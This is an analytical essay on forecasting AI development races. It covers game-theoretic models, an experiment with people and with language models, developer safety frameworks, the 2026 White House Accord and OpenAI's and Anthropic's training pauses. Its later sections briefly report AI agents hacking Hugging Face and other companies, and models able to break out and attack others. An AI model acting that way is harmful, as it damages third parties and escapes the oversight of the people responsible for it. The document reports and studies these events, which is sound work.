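*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to deploy a military technology. In each period a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that learns enough can eventually deploy without risk.

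In one example, losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster and one state starts a step ahead. The states' behaviour depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time a state deploys it:

- **Above about 20 percent**, both wait while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if the laggard catches up.
- **Between about 17 and 20 percent**, the laggard waits, but both use the powerful version if they become level.
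- **Below about 17 percent**, both use the most powerful version they can build at every stage.

Suppose researchers cut the powerful version's risk per deployment from 22 to 16 percent. By the model's formulas, the states' response raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 percent to 17 percent. A forecaster who holds behaviour fixed would expect no change, because neither state was using the powerful version before the cut. Even if researchers then reduced the risk per deployment almost to the weaker version's 5 percent, the overall chance of disaster would still be slightly above 5 percent.

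These figures describe the least dangerous equilibrium at each level of risk, so they assume that the states coordinate well. When losing is 60 percent as bad as a disaster, the states use the powerful version at higher levels of risk, and making it safer helps over a wider range of risk levels. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire between rivals who would only mildly mind losing and who have held back because the technology is dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share partial results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or focus on making a weaker version safe enough to be the obvious choice.

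To apply this to AI developers, a forecaster would first ask whether the developers are holding anything back because it is dangerous. If they already release their best model, they have no more dangerous one that a safety improvement would lead them to release, and Gan's partial offset is the better guide.

### One developer slows down

Suppose one of Gan's three developers cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the level a common rule would set for all of them, while its rivals stay at 50 percent. That developer removes nearly all of its own third of the hazard. The industry's cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.94, and the risk falls to 61 percent.

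When the rivals can respond, they slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls a little further, to 57 percent. Gan repeats the analysis for milder restraint. The column that holds the rivals fixed follows from his formulas.

| Restrained developer's research share, percent | Rivals' new share, percent | Risk with rivals fixed, percent | Risk after rivals respond, percent | Risk if all adopt the share, percent | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved, percent |
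|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 35 | 61 | 57 | 6 | 27 |
| 5 | 44 | 67 | 65 | 40 | 28 |
| 10 | 46 | 69 | 68 | 52 | 30 |

In this case, a forecast that assumes developers don't respond to each other is slightly too pessimistic. But one developer acting alone still achieves less than a third of what a rule covering every developer would, because its rivals create two thirds of the hazard.

Rivals don't always slow down. When one developer falls behind, the others become more likely to win, and this pulls them in two directions. A month of extra lead changes a middling chance of winning by more than it changes a small one, which makes speed more rewarding. But each rival now expects to win more, so a catastrophe would cost it more, which makes speed less attractive. Let *p* be a developer's chance of winning, Π the prize and *B* the value of the business that each survivor keeps. As a fraction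 of what the developer expects to earn, the reward for arriving a month earlier is

*κ* × Π*p*(1 − *p*)/(*B* + Π*p*)

where *κ* is the strength of the contest. When *N* developers are level, *p* is 1/*N*, and the reward falls as *p* rises if

Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

Rivals then respond to a small slowdown by slowing down. If the prize is smaller than this, they speed up.

| Number of developers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
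|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize above which rivals slow down, as a multiple of *B* | 0 | 3 | 8 | 15 |

With two developers, the rival always slows. With five, the number of main US developers, rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than 15 times what each survivor keeps. The expectation that high stakes will make restraint spread may therefore hold for two developers but not for five.

Gan's baseline has three developers and a prize of exactly 3*B*, which puts it on the boundary, where rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown. With this prize, the reward for speed peaks when each developer has a one-third chance of winning, and any large change lowers it. If one developer drops far behind, the other two each have nearly an even chance, and they slow to 35 percent because their hurdle falls from 8.25 to about 7.5 percent. With five developers and the same prize, one developer's withdrawal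 would raise the others' hurdle from 12.5 to 13.3 percent. In Gan's calibration they are already at their maximum speed, but if they could accelerate, a forecast that held rivals' speeds fixed would be too optimistic.

Restraint by the leader also lets a laggard catch up, which can raise or lower the shared risk depending on how hostile the laggard is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only once it has caught up, so closing the gap raises the risk. A very hostile laggard that is already fairly capable cuts corners on safety while it is behind, so the risk falls if it catches up.

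In Gan's model, a promise by all three developers to adopt the 0.06 percent share wouldn't hold. At that share, another month of delay removes 0.25 percent of hazard, far below the 8.3 percent that a racing developer requires, so each would gain by speeding up again. But Gan's developers choose once and can't react to a broken promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can watch each other, and pacing can last. A forecaster who thinks rivals would detect a breach within a few months should give a pledge better odds than Gan does, and can look for evidence in the conditions about rivals that developers have put in writing.

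### Publishing every finding

Openness seems likely to speed up a race, since it hands each developer's discoveries to its competitors. In Gan's model, complete openness has the opposite effect. Suppose every developer publishes its capability findings at once, so that all of them work from one shared frontier. Two things change:

1. Nobody can get ahead. A developer's research brings every developer's arrival forward equally, so it can't improve its own chance of winning the prize.
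2. Each developer takes account of all the hazard its research adds. With three developers, one developer's extra research moves the shared frontier a third as far as the same increase by all three. It gets a third of the benefit of arriving earlier and causes a third of the extra hazard. The thirds cancel, so it weighs the whole hazard against its own impatience, as a common rule would.

The hurdle drops to the discount rate, so developers reach the same outcome as under the common rule, with a 6 percent risk. Removing only the contest would leave a 12 percent risk.

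In Gan's formulas, openness has no effect if developers don't change their behaviour. At a research share of 50 percent, the takeoff period is 18 months with or without publication, because he assumes that three developers who pool their findings progress no faster than one working alone. In reality, they could stop repeating each other's experiments, so they would probably progress faster at a given research share.

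Gan also lists ways that real releases fall short of the ideal. A developer that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, which restores part of the contest. Research that it never publishes gives it a private reason to speed up. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can also read the findings. Publishing also has to be compulsory, because otherwise a developer gains by keeping its findings secret while reading everyone else's. Gan interprets the hazard as AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, so his result excludes the harm that criminals could do with published methods.

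A forecaster should therefore not use the 6 percent figure for an ordinary release of a trained model, which shares one finished product, often after the developer has started work on the next one.

### Giving away part of the prize

A windfall clause is a promise by developers to donate much of their profits from AI to good causes if those profits are enormous. Because the clause only changes who gets the money afterwards, it affects safety only if developers respond by changing their behaviour.

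Bova and colleagues add the clause to the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which enmity, *e*, measures how bad a rival's win is compared with a catastrophe. The winner donates a fraction *τ* of the prize. Developers also have an opinion about the donations. Let *w* measure how bad it is, on the same scale, for the prize to go to those causes. Developers then behave as if their enmity were

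*e* × (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τw*)

If a leader is 0.2 ahead, everyone knows everyone's capability and *e* is 0.5, the leader's safety without a clause is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the risk is 60 percent. If the winner donates half the prize and *w* is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.28, the leader's safety rises to 0.72 and the risk falls to 28 percent. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.4 to 0.65, because its better chance of surviving to enjoy the prize outweighs the reduction in the prize's size.

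The leader would do even better with a larger pledge. The best clause for it is the smallest one that produces total safety, here a pledge of 65 percent, which gives it 0.87. In general, the leader gains from such a clause if *w* is no more than 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is its safety without one. This condition is easier to meet when the race is more dangerous.

A developer might still prefer to let its rivals sign and keep its own winnings. Bova and colleagues propose a clause that takes effect only if every developer signs, so each compares a race in which all have pledged with one in which nobody has. They find that developers who sign early seldom want to abandon the clause after learning who is ahead, although the leader may want to weaken it. A harder problem is that a developer with enormous profits may have the power to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money.

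In Gan's model, if developers gave away two thirds of the prize and placed no value on the donations, the contest's part of the hurdle would halve. The risk would then fall from 75 to 49 percent, the same drop as when the contest is half as strong.

### Changing the price of compute

Governments can make compute more expensive with taxes or cheaper with subsidies. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but can also make its system harder to keep safe.

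Three numbers determine the effect of a price change. Safety improves with safety compute at a rate *α*, performance improves with performance compute at a rate *β*, and *θ* measures how much better performance undermines safety. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

*c*^(*α* − *θβ*)

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5. If *θ* is 2, doubling all compute multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71. If *θ* is 0.5, it multiplies them by 1.19. A higher compute price makes developers buy less, so it raises the odds of safety in the first case and lowers them in the second. In the computed equilibria for identical developers, too, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Whether a chip tax would help therefore depends on whether, as compute grows, safety gets harder faster than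 the extra compute makes it easier. Nobody has measured this for frontier systems.

A subsidy for one developer also changes the gap between that developer and its rivals. A very large subsidy makes the race almost perfectly safe, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety. This conclusion would weaken if the developer also wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake. Moderate subsidies can backfire, and Jensen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about them from the extreme case.

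A government subsidy to the more careful of two developers improves safety if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If the two differ only a little, the subsidy often reduces safety, because it puts pressure on the less careful developer to cut corners. If the careful developer would also suffer more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise its rival. This relieves the pressure on the rival, and the careful developer won't sacrifice as much safety to keep up as the rival would.

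Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of values and did not prove them mathematically, so exceptions may exist between the combinations they tried.

### The White House Accord

The five main US developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary deal in which each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to make sure its internal controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

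The Accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In the first run of the method, a forecaster estimates the Accord's direct effect with developers' speed held fixed. If the audits lead every developer to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, which is a generous assumption, the risk falls to about 46 percent. In the second run, developers speed up and the risk is 54 percent. If a common rule on research shares accompanied the same safety effort, the risk would be 4 percent. Gan concludes that the Accord can reduce risk but won't slow the race, since each developer gains as much as before by speeding up. The Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but on his reasoning a law with the same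 four requirements would still let developers choose their own speed.

A cut from 75 to 54 percent would be a large achievement for a voluntary agreement, if the audits had that effect. The Accord does not require a particular safety share, so the 21-point cut is closer to an upper estimate than a forecast.

Audits could also help in two ways that Gan's calculation leaves out. The first is by changing what developers believe. Suppose the true risk at full speed is 75 percent but the developers think it is 25 percent. Gan's calibration for a 25 percent risk puts their hurdle at only 1.7 percent. If auditors convinced them of the true figure, his formulas imply that they would cut research to about 1.3 percent of compute, take about 44 months and face a risk of about 22 percent, without any rule on speed. This assumes that developers believe the auditor completely. An audit could also speed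 them up if it found less danger than they feared. Still, the calculation suggests that the quality of the evidence could matter more than the extra safety work.

Audits could also prepare for a later limit on speed, since enforcing a common research share requires measuring how developers use their compute. The policy institute IFP proposes preparing for pacing through transparency about automated AI research, more government expertise and a fully verifiable data centre. If some kinds of automated research proved severely dangerous, pacing would give developers incentives to move resources from that research to safety work or serving customers. IFP wants early measures to be useful even if the danger proves small, and to avoid putting cautious companies at a systematic disadvantage. A safety audit that applies to every developer fits both aims better than one developer's decision to slow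 down.

The Accord's effect will also depend on how much the auditors reveal to competitors. It doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Publishing them could reassure a developer that its rivals aren't secretly racing, or alert it that they are close behind, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities can raise or lower risk. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which has raised antitrust concerns. An agreement to limit research would raise more, so a forecaster who expects the Accord to become a common rule should allow time for legislators or competition authorities to permit one.

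## Checking the model against how people, AI models and developers behave

The forecasts in the previous section, including the one for the White House Accord, depend on assumptions about how developers will react. Nobody can rerun the real race to test these assumptions, but a forecaster can compare them with how people behave when they race for money, how AI models play the same game, and what developers have done since 2025.

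### People in a race with a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. Each ran an imaginary company and raced against one other player. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in the round:

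| Points for one round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a cap of 60 percent, someone who won after playing Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20 percent chance of a setback. The same risk applied to tied players but not to losers.

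These rules give the following expected points for a race of exactly nine rounds:

| What the player does | What the rival does | Cap 10% | Cap 60% | Cap 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

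A lead of half a step is enough to win, so even with the highest cap, a single Unsafe round against a careful rival is very profitable. In the 2013 race model, too, the highest score wins, however small the gap.

Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the cap was 60 or 90 percent. This didn't support the prediction Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting data, that players would choose Safe more often with the higher cap. Also contrary to the researchers' expectations, players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict Unsafe play.

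The researchers then added the group with a 10 percent cap, whose players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. In a simple comparison, this was significantly more than in the other two groups. But the three groups played on different dates, and 69 percent of the new group came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, other characteristics and the effect paired players have on each other, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

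Their main findings come from a further search of the data that they hadn't registered in advance:

- **The rival's last choice.** If both players were level and had just played Safe, a switch to Unsafe by the rival multiplied a player's odds of playing Unsafe next by about 1.8. That would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent.
- **The first round.** Players who opened with Unsafe had about 1.2 times the odds of playing it later, though the evidence for this is weak in the fullest analysis.
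- **Falling behind.** After a round in which both had played Safe, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of Unsafe by about 1.3.

The effect of falling behind gives the paper its title, but it is fragile. It is barely statistically significant by the usual test if the analysis includes first-round choices (*p* = 0.048), and not significant otherwise (*p* = 0.113). It also depends on the previous round. By the same estimates, when both players have just played Unsafe, a player who is further behind is slightly *less* likely to play Unsafe again. Exploratory results like these need to be tested on a fresh sample, because a search for enough patterns in one dataset will find some by chance.

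The response to the rival is stronger, but its size is uncertain too. In the type of analysis they had registered, Fernández Domingos and Han let each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play. The multiplier then falls from 1.8 to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. A pair's general level might be high because the two players were similar people, or because they provoked each other, in which case this analysis hides part of the response.

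The first round offers a cleaner test because the players are strangers and choose simultaneously, so neither opening choice can be a reaction to the other. If players choose Unsafe more often in round two when their rival opened with Unsafe than when their rival opened with Safe, the rival's choice is very probably the cause. The published regressions pool all rounds from the second onwards, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as cause and effect.

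The experiment offers race models modest support for the idea that competitors become more careless when their rivals are careless, but it doesn't give forecasters a number they could use for real developers. It had no group without a rival, so nobody knows how many people would have chosen Unsafe anyway for the extra points. A setback also hurt only the player who had it, whereas the catastrophes in most of the models above hurt everyone.

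### Language models in the same race

Recruiting people is slow, and a £2 payment doesn't attract chief executives, so it would be convenient to have AI models play the developers instead. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game and compared 60 records of play per model with the 340 human records.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds, percent | What best predicted the next choice |
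|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 | Distance ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | Risk cap |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 | Nothing stood out |
| People | 56 | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73 | Risk cap |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83 | Risk cap |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. A forecaster who used one of these models as a stand-in for people could therefore report that either 17 or 83 percent of choices in an AI race are unsafe, depending on the model chosen.

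A model can match people's average without making choices the way they do. GPT-5.4-nano's average is within two points of people's, but nothing in the game predicts its choices well, while people respond mostly to their rival. Claude Sonnet 5 responds to its rival much as people do, but plays Unsafe less than half as often.

People also differ from one another far more than copies of one model do. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns, and all eleven occurred among people. Every Claude Opus 5 record fit one of just two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fit one of three. This matters for races because one reckless developer can be enough to cause a disaster, and a simulation in which all players behave alike will not include an unusual one.

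The models' behavior also changes greatly with the prompt. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as risk-loving instead of risk-averse, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. A simulated chief executive who takes risks may therefore only be following the forecaster's description.

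A model may also play the game without correctly tracking the race or working out the payoffs. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. The seven may be more accurate, but a sensible-looking move isn't evidence that they are.

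People didn't behave as theory predicts either. At its main settings, the evolutionary race model behind the experiment predicts Unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time for caps of 10, 60 and 90 percent. People played Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han matched the human results more closely by making imitation depend 200 times less on payoffs and adding more random experimentation, which pulls every prediction towards 50 percent. A forecaster who relies on a sharp threshold in a race model, such as a danger level above which everyone becomes careful, should expect real behaviour to change more gradually, if it changes at all.

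In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. But the payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed with the number of players, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of competition itself.

Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the cap was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its rival was another copy of Claude Opus 5 facing the same cap, so the two made similar choices because they had the same information and habits. This made the model seem to respond strongly to its rival's last move. Researchers who study real AI developers could make the same mistake, since two developers that buy the same chips and read the same papers can look just as responsive to each other.

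### Safety frameworks that mention rivals

Developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks from their models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Some frameworks state that the developer's safeguards may depend on what its rivals do, which is the closest developers come to publishing their best responses.

OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI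 said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

In the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones.

Anthropic changed its position most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment didn't depend on what rivals did, so on paper Anthropic behaved as a single-actor forecast assumes.

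In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. One executive's explanation, which Semafor quotes, was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes some promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains these:

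| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
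| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI doing AI research has probably helped double the pace of progress.

The first promise agrees in direction with the 2013 model with public information, in which a leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger. The second resembles the assurance game. The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards, the case that most worries race modellers. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. It added a clarification to this effect in April 2026.

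A forecaster can enter these promises directly into a race model as rules for what one developer does in each situation. But the first two depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, who keep their best models private. If the evidence never becomes clear enough, those two promises never take effect.

Anthropic's stated reason for the change is strategic. It says that the situation in which others press ahead with weak protections "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. A simpler explanation doesn't involve rivals. A promise to pause restricts a developer little while dangerous capabilities are years away and a great deal once they are close, so a developer with no competitors might also want to loosen it. Anthropic also gives a technical reason, which is that it can't yet specify in detail which tests and protections future models will need.

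How developers use their frameworks could show which explanation is right, though the wording alone can't. If developers are responding to rivals, one would relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous system without them, and keep them when competitors' safeguards are strong. If the reason is cost, it would relax them whenever they become expensive. OpenAI's clause is useful for testing this because each adjustment has to be public and would therefore have a date. Neither of OpenAI's two August 2026 announcements about its Astra model, discussed below, reports an adjustment.

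### Release dates, testing time and spending

AI developers often release models within days of each other, and commentators tend to treat this as proof of a race. Some of it is bound to be coincidence. Suppose five developers each release a major model every four months on average, at dates that have nothing to do with one another. The four rivals of any one developer then release a model about every 30 days between them. The chance that at least one does so in the two weeks after a given launch is

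1 − e^(−14/30) = 37 percent

More than a third of launches would therefore appear to get a quick reply even if no developer was responding to another. Shared causes push the figure higher. A new generation of chips reaches several developers in the same months, a published method gives them all the same idea, and staff who change jobs take plans with them.

Executives' statements are of limited help in checking whether developers respond to each other. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's best. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". It released o3-mini before the month was over, but Altman had already said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January. So although his remark is good evidence that he wanted to respond to R1, the launch is not evidence that he did.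 Ding had the same difficulty with Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview.

To measure a response in release dates, a forecaster would need the launch date a developer planned before it heard about the rival's model and the date it actually launched. Internal planning documents would show the planned date, and auditors or courts may one day see them. The forecaster would also need to know how the developer changed the date. Cutting a month of training or testing changes the quantities in the race models, but holding a finished model for a few days to spoil a rival's launch is a way to compete for attention and does not speed up research.

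Testing time is the more worrying case. In April 2025, The Decoder cited reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition is an obvious explanation, but reviews might have become shorter without it, because OpenAI had automated part of its testing, and a developer that frequently releases small improvements has less to check each time than one that releases a large improvement once a year.

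A developer can also change its testing for internal reasons. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It explained in its policy's changelog that the shorter interval had forced teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. The change may therefore have improved Anthropic's precautions, even though an observer counting assessments per year would have concluded that it was cutting them.

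The number of days spent testing is therefore a poor measure unless we also know how much work was done in them. Better data would record, for every model, how much testing the safety team asked for, how much it got, and whether the plan changed after a competitor's announcement. If reviews shrink steadily whatever competitors do, a trend line describes them well enough. But if they shrink mainly when a competitor is about to launch, the trend line will be misleading as soon as the number of competitors changes.

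**Spending** is easier to observe, since the largest companies report it every quarter, but it is no easier to interpret. Take the two developers from the first section, each of which changes its budget by *b* dollars when the other adds one. If each also has independent reasons of its own to raise or lower spending, and these vary equally for both, the correlation between the changes in their budgets is

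2*b*/(1 + *b*²)

When *b* is 0.5, the correlation between the two budgets is 0.8. The correlation is also 0.8 if *b* is zero, so that neither developer responds to the other, but 80 percent of the variation in each budget comes from something they share, such as chip prices or investors' enthusiasm. No amount of data on how closely the two budgets move together could distinguish these cases.

An event that directly affects only one developer can separate the effect of rivalry from other causes of spending. If a power shortage forces developer 1 to spend $10 billion less and developer 2 then cuts its own budget by $5 billion, *b* is 0.5. If developer 2 doesn't change its budget, *b* is zero. Economists look for such events to measure how one company affects another. The event must affect developer 2 only through developer 1's spending. A power shortage at one site may leave more chips for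 everybody else, which would raise developer 2's spending for reasons unrelated to rivalry.

### Developers that held back in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model, because of its own assessment of the model's hacking ability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The pause applied to work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

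Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a larger slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It cited the findings about Astra and a recent incident, not involving Astra, in which its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forkast called this the first time a frontier developer had stopped its largest training effort over safety concerns.

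Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the hack cost $4 million to $15 million, which is very little for a company of its size. The lasting effects are larger. OpenAI reports research delays and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the work it monitors. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and said that the model needed stronger safeguards.

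The pause contradicts any forecast in which developers always go as fast as they technically can. But a developer with no competitors would have done the same if it followed a fixed rule to stop when its tests reached a certain level and resume when its safeguards had caught up. The Preparedness Framework already contained the Critical level, and neither reason OpenAI gave concerns another developer. The pause fits the pacing rule in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it would also fit a single-actor forecast that included a safety threshold.

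It is also a small counterexample so far, because two weeks is less than 3 percent of an 18-month takeoff period. How the hold on the largest run affects a forecast depends on how long the hold lasts and how much of the work OpenAI could move to smaller runs in the meantime.

What competitors did is more relevant to a race model. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on September 2 that Anthropic had paused some training too. The two developers held back within weeks of each other, which is consistent with the mutual restraint that some models predict, but each might have paused without hearing about the other. Anthropic's pause also followed hacks by AI agents, and similar models, trained in similar ways, had caused similar trouble. The same circumstances can lead to the same decision, as with the two copies of Claude Opus 5.

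Developers that had no such incident would provide a better test. If they slowed down after August 18, OpenAI's example or its warning probably influenced them. If they sped up, they may have seen an opportunity. Gan's model allows for either, depending on the size of the prize and the number of developers. A forecaster would need to know how much compute these developers planned to use for training that autumn and how much they used, and neither figure is public. Even with those figures, the two-week pause was probably too short to reveal much, since OpenAI announced its full extent only afterwards. The hold on the largest run was public while it was under way, so rivals had time to react.

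Such a comparison would rest on very few developers and a single event. It would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI told its rivals several things at once: that it was slowing down, that it had a very capable model and that models like theirs could break out and attack other companies. A rival that became more careful might have been reacting only to the danger. A second case, in which a developer slows down for a reason that reveals nothing about the technology, such as a lawsuit or a failed data centre, would help separate the effect of the slowdown from the effect of the other news.

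### Calls to pace the frontier

Executives also began to say in public that the industry might have to slow down. On July 28, 2026, three weeks before OpenAI announced its pause, Altman said in a podcast that the company might need to pace development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to pace frontier development. In Kanchwala's article *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman responded to such calls by backing safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but insisted that pacing didn't mean stopping innovation. He warned against both losing control of AI and concentrating power over it in a few hands.

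The White House Accord followed the same month but set no limit on speed. On November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of thresholds before going on. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary, notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

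OpenAI's strategic reason for wanting a common rule is that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. Anthropic's policy rests on the same reasoning. Both companies are in effect claiming that they would slow down if the others did.

If the claim is sincere, it rules out a deadlock, in which developers would rather race than all show restraint. It doesn't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because players in either game have good reason to ask for a common rule.

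The statements also don't show that developers are responding to one another. Altman's July remark came before Amodei's September call, so it can't have been a reply to it. As models become more capable and incidents more frequent, journalists, employees and governments ask executives at every company the same questions, so the executives would probably start to talk about caution at about the same time even if they ignored each other.

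A developer's sacrifices are more informative than its requests. According to the same summary, OpenAI says its pause in training and evaluation puts it at a competitive disadvantage, and it chose to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. These scores help others judge how fast OpenAI is progressing, so a company that cared only about its lead would have reason to keep them private. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and a developer confident of its position may lose little by revealing it.

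A stronger test would be an offer with a condition that outsiders can check. A developer could name a training run that it will postpone if, say, two named competitors let the same auditor confirm that they have postponed theirs. If the competitors accept and the developer then keeps its word, its behaviour depends on theirs in a way that trends in chips or ideas can't explain. If it goes ahead anyway, or never had a use for the run, the offer was not a real commitment. None of the calls made in 2026 was specific enough to fail this test.

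## Reporting a forecast when rivals' responses are uncertain

Neither the experiments nor the developers' conduct in 2026 shows how strongly developers respond to each other. A forecaster therefore usually has several race models and no good reason to choose one, but the person who asked for the forecast still wants a date and a probability.

### Weighting the models

A forecaster who is unsure which model is right can run each one separately and average the results, weighting each model by the probability that it is right. For example, a forecaster who starts from Gan's takeoff forecast for three developers might give a 30 percent weight to a model in which a merger leaves two developers, 50 percent to one in which three remain, and 20 percent to one in which a fourth enters.

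| Developers | Weight, percent | Takeoff period, months | Catastrophe probability, percent | Forecast with behaviour fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 27.7 | 53 | 18 months, 75 percent |
| 3 | 50 | 18.0 | 75 | 18 months, 75 percent |
| 4 | 20 | 14.6 | 81 | 18 months, 75 percent |
| Weighted average | | 20.2 | 70 | 18 months, 75 percent |

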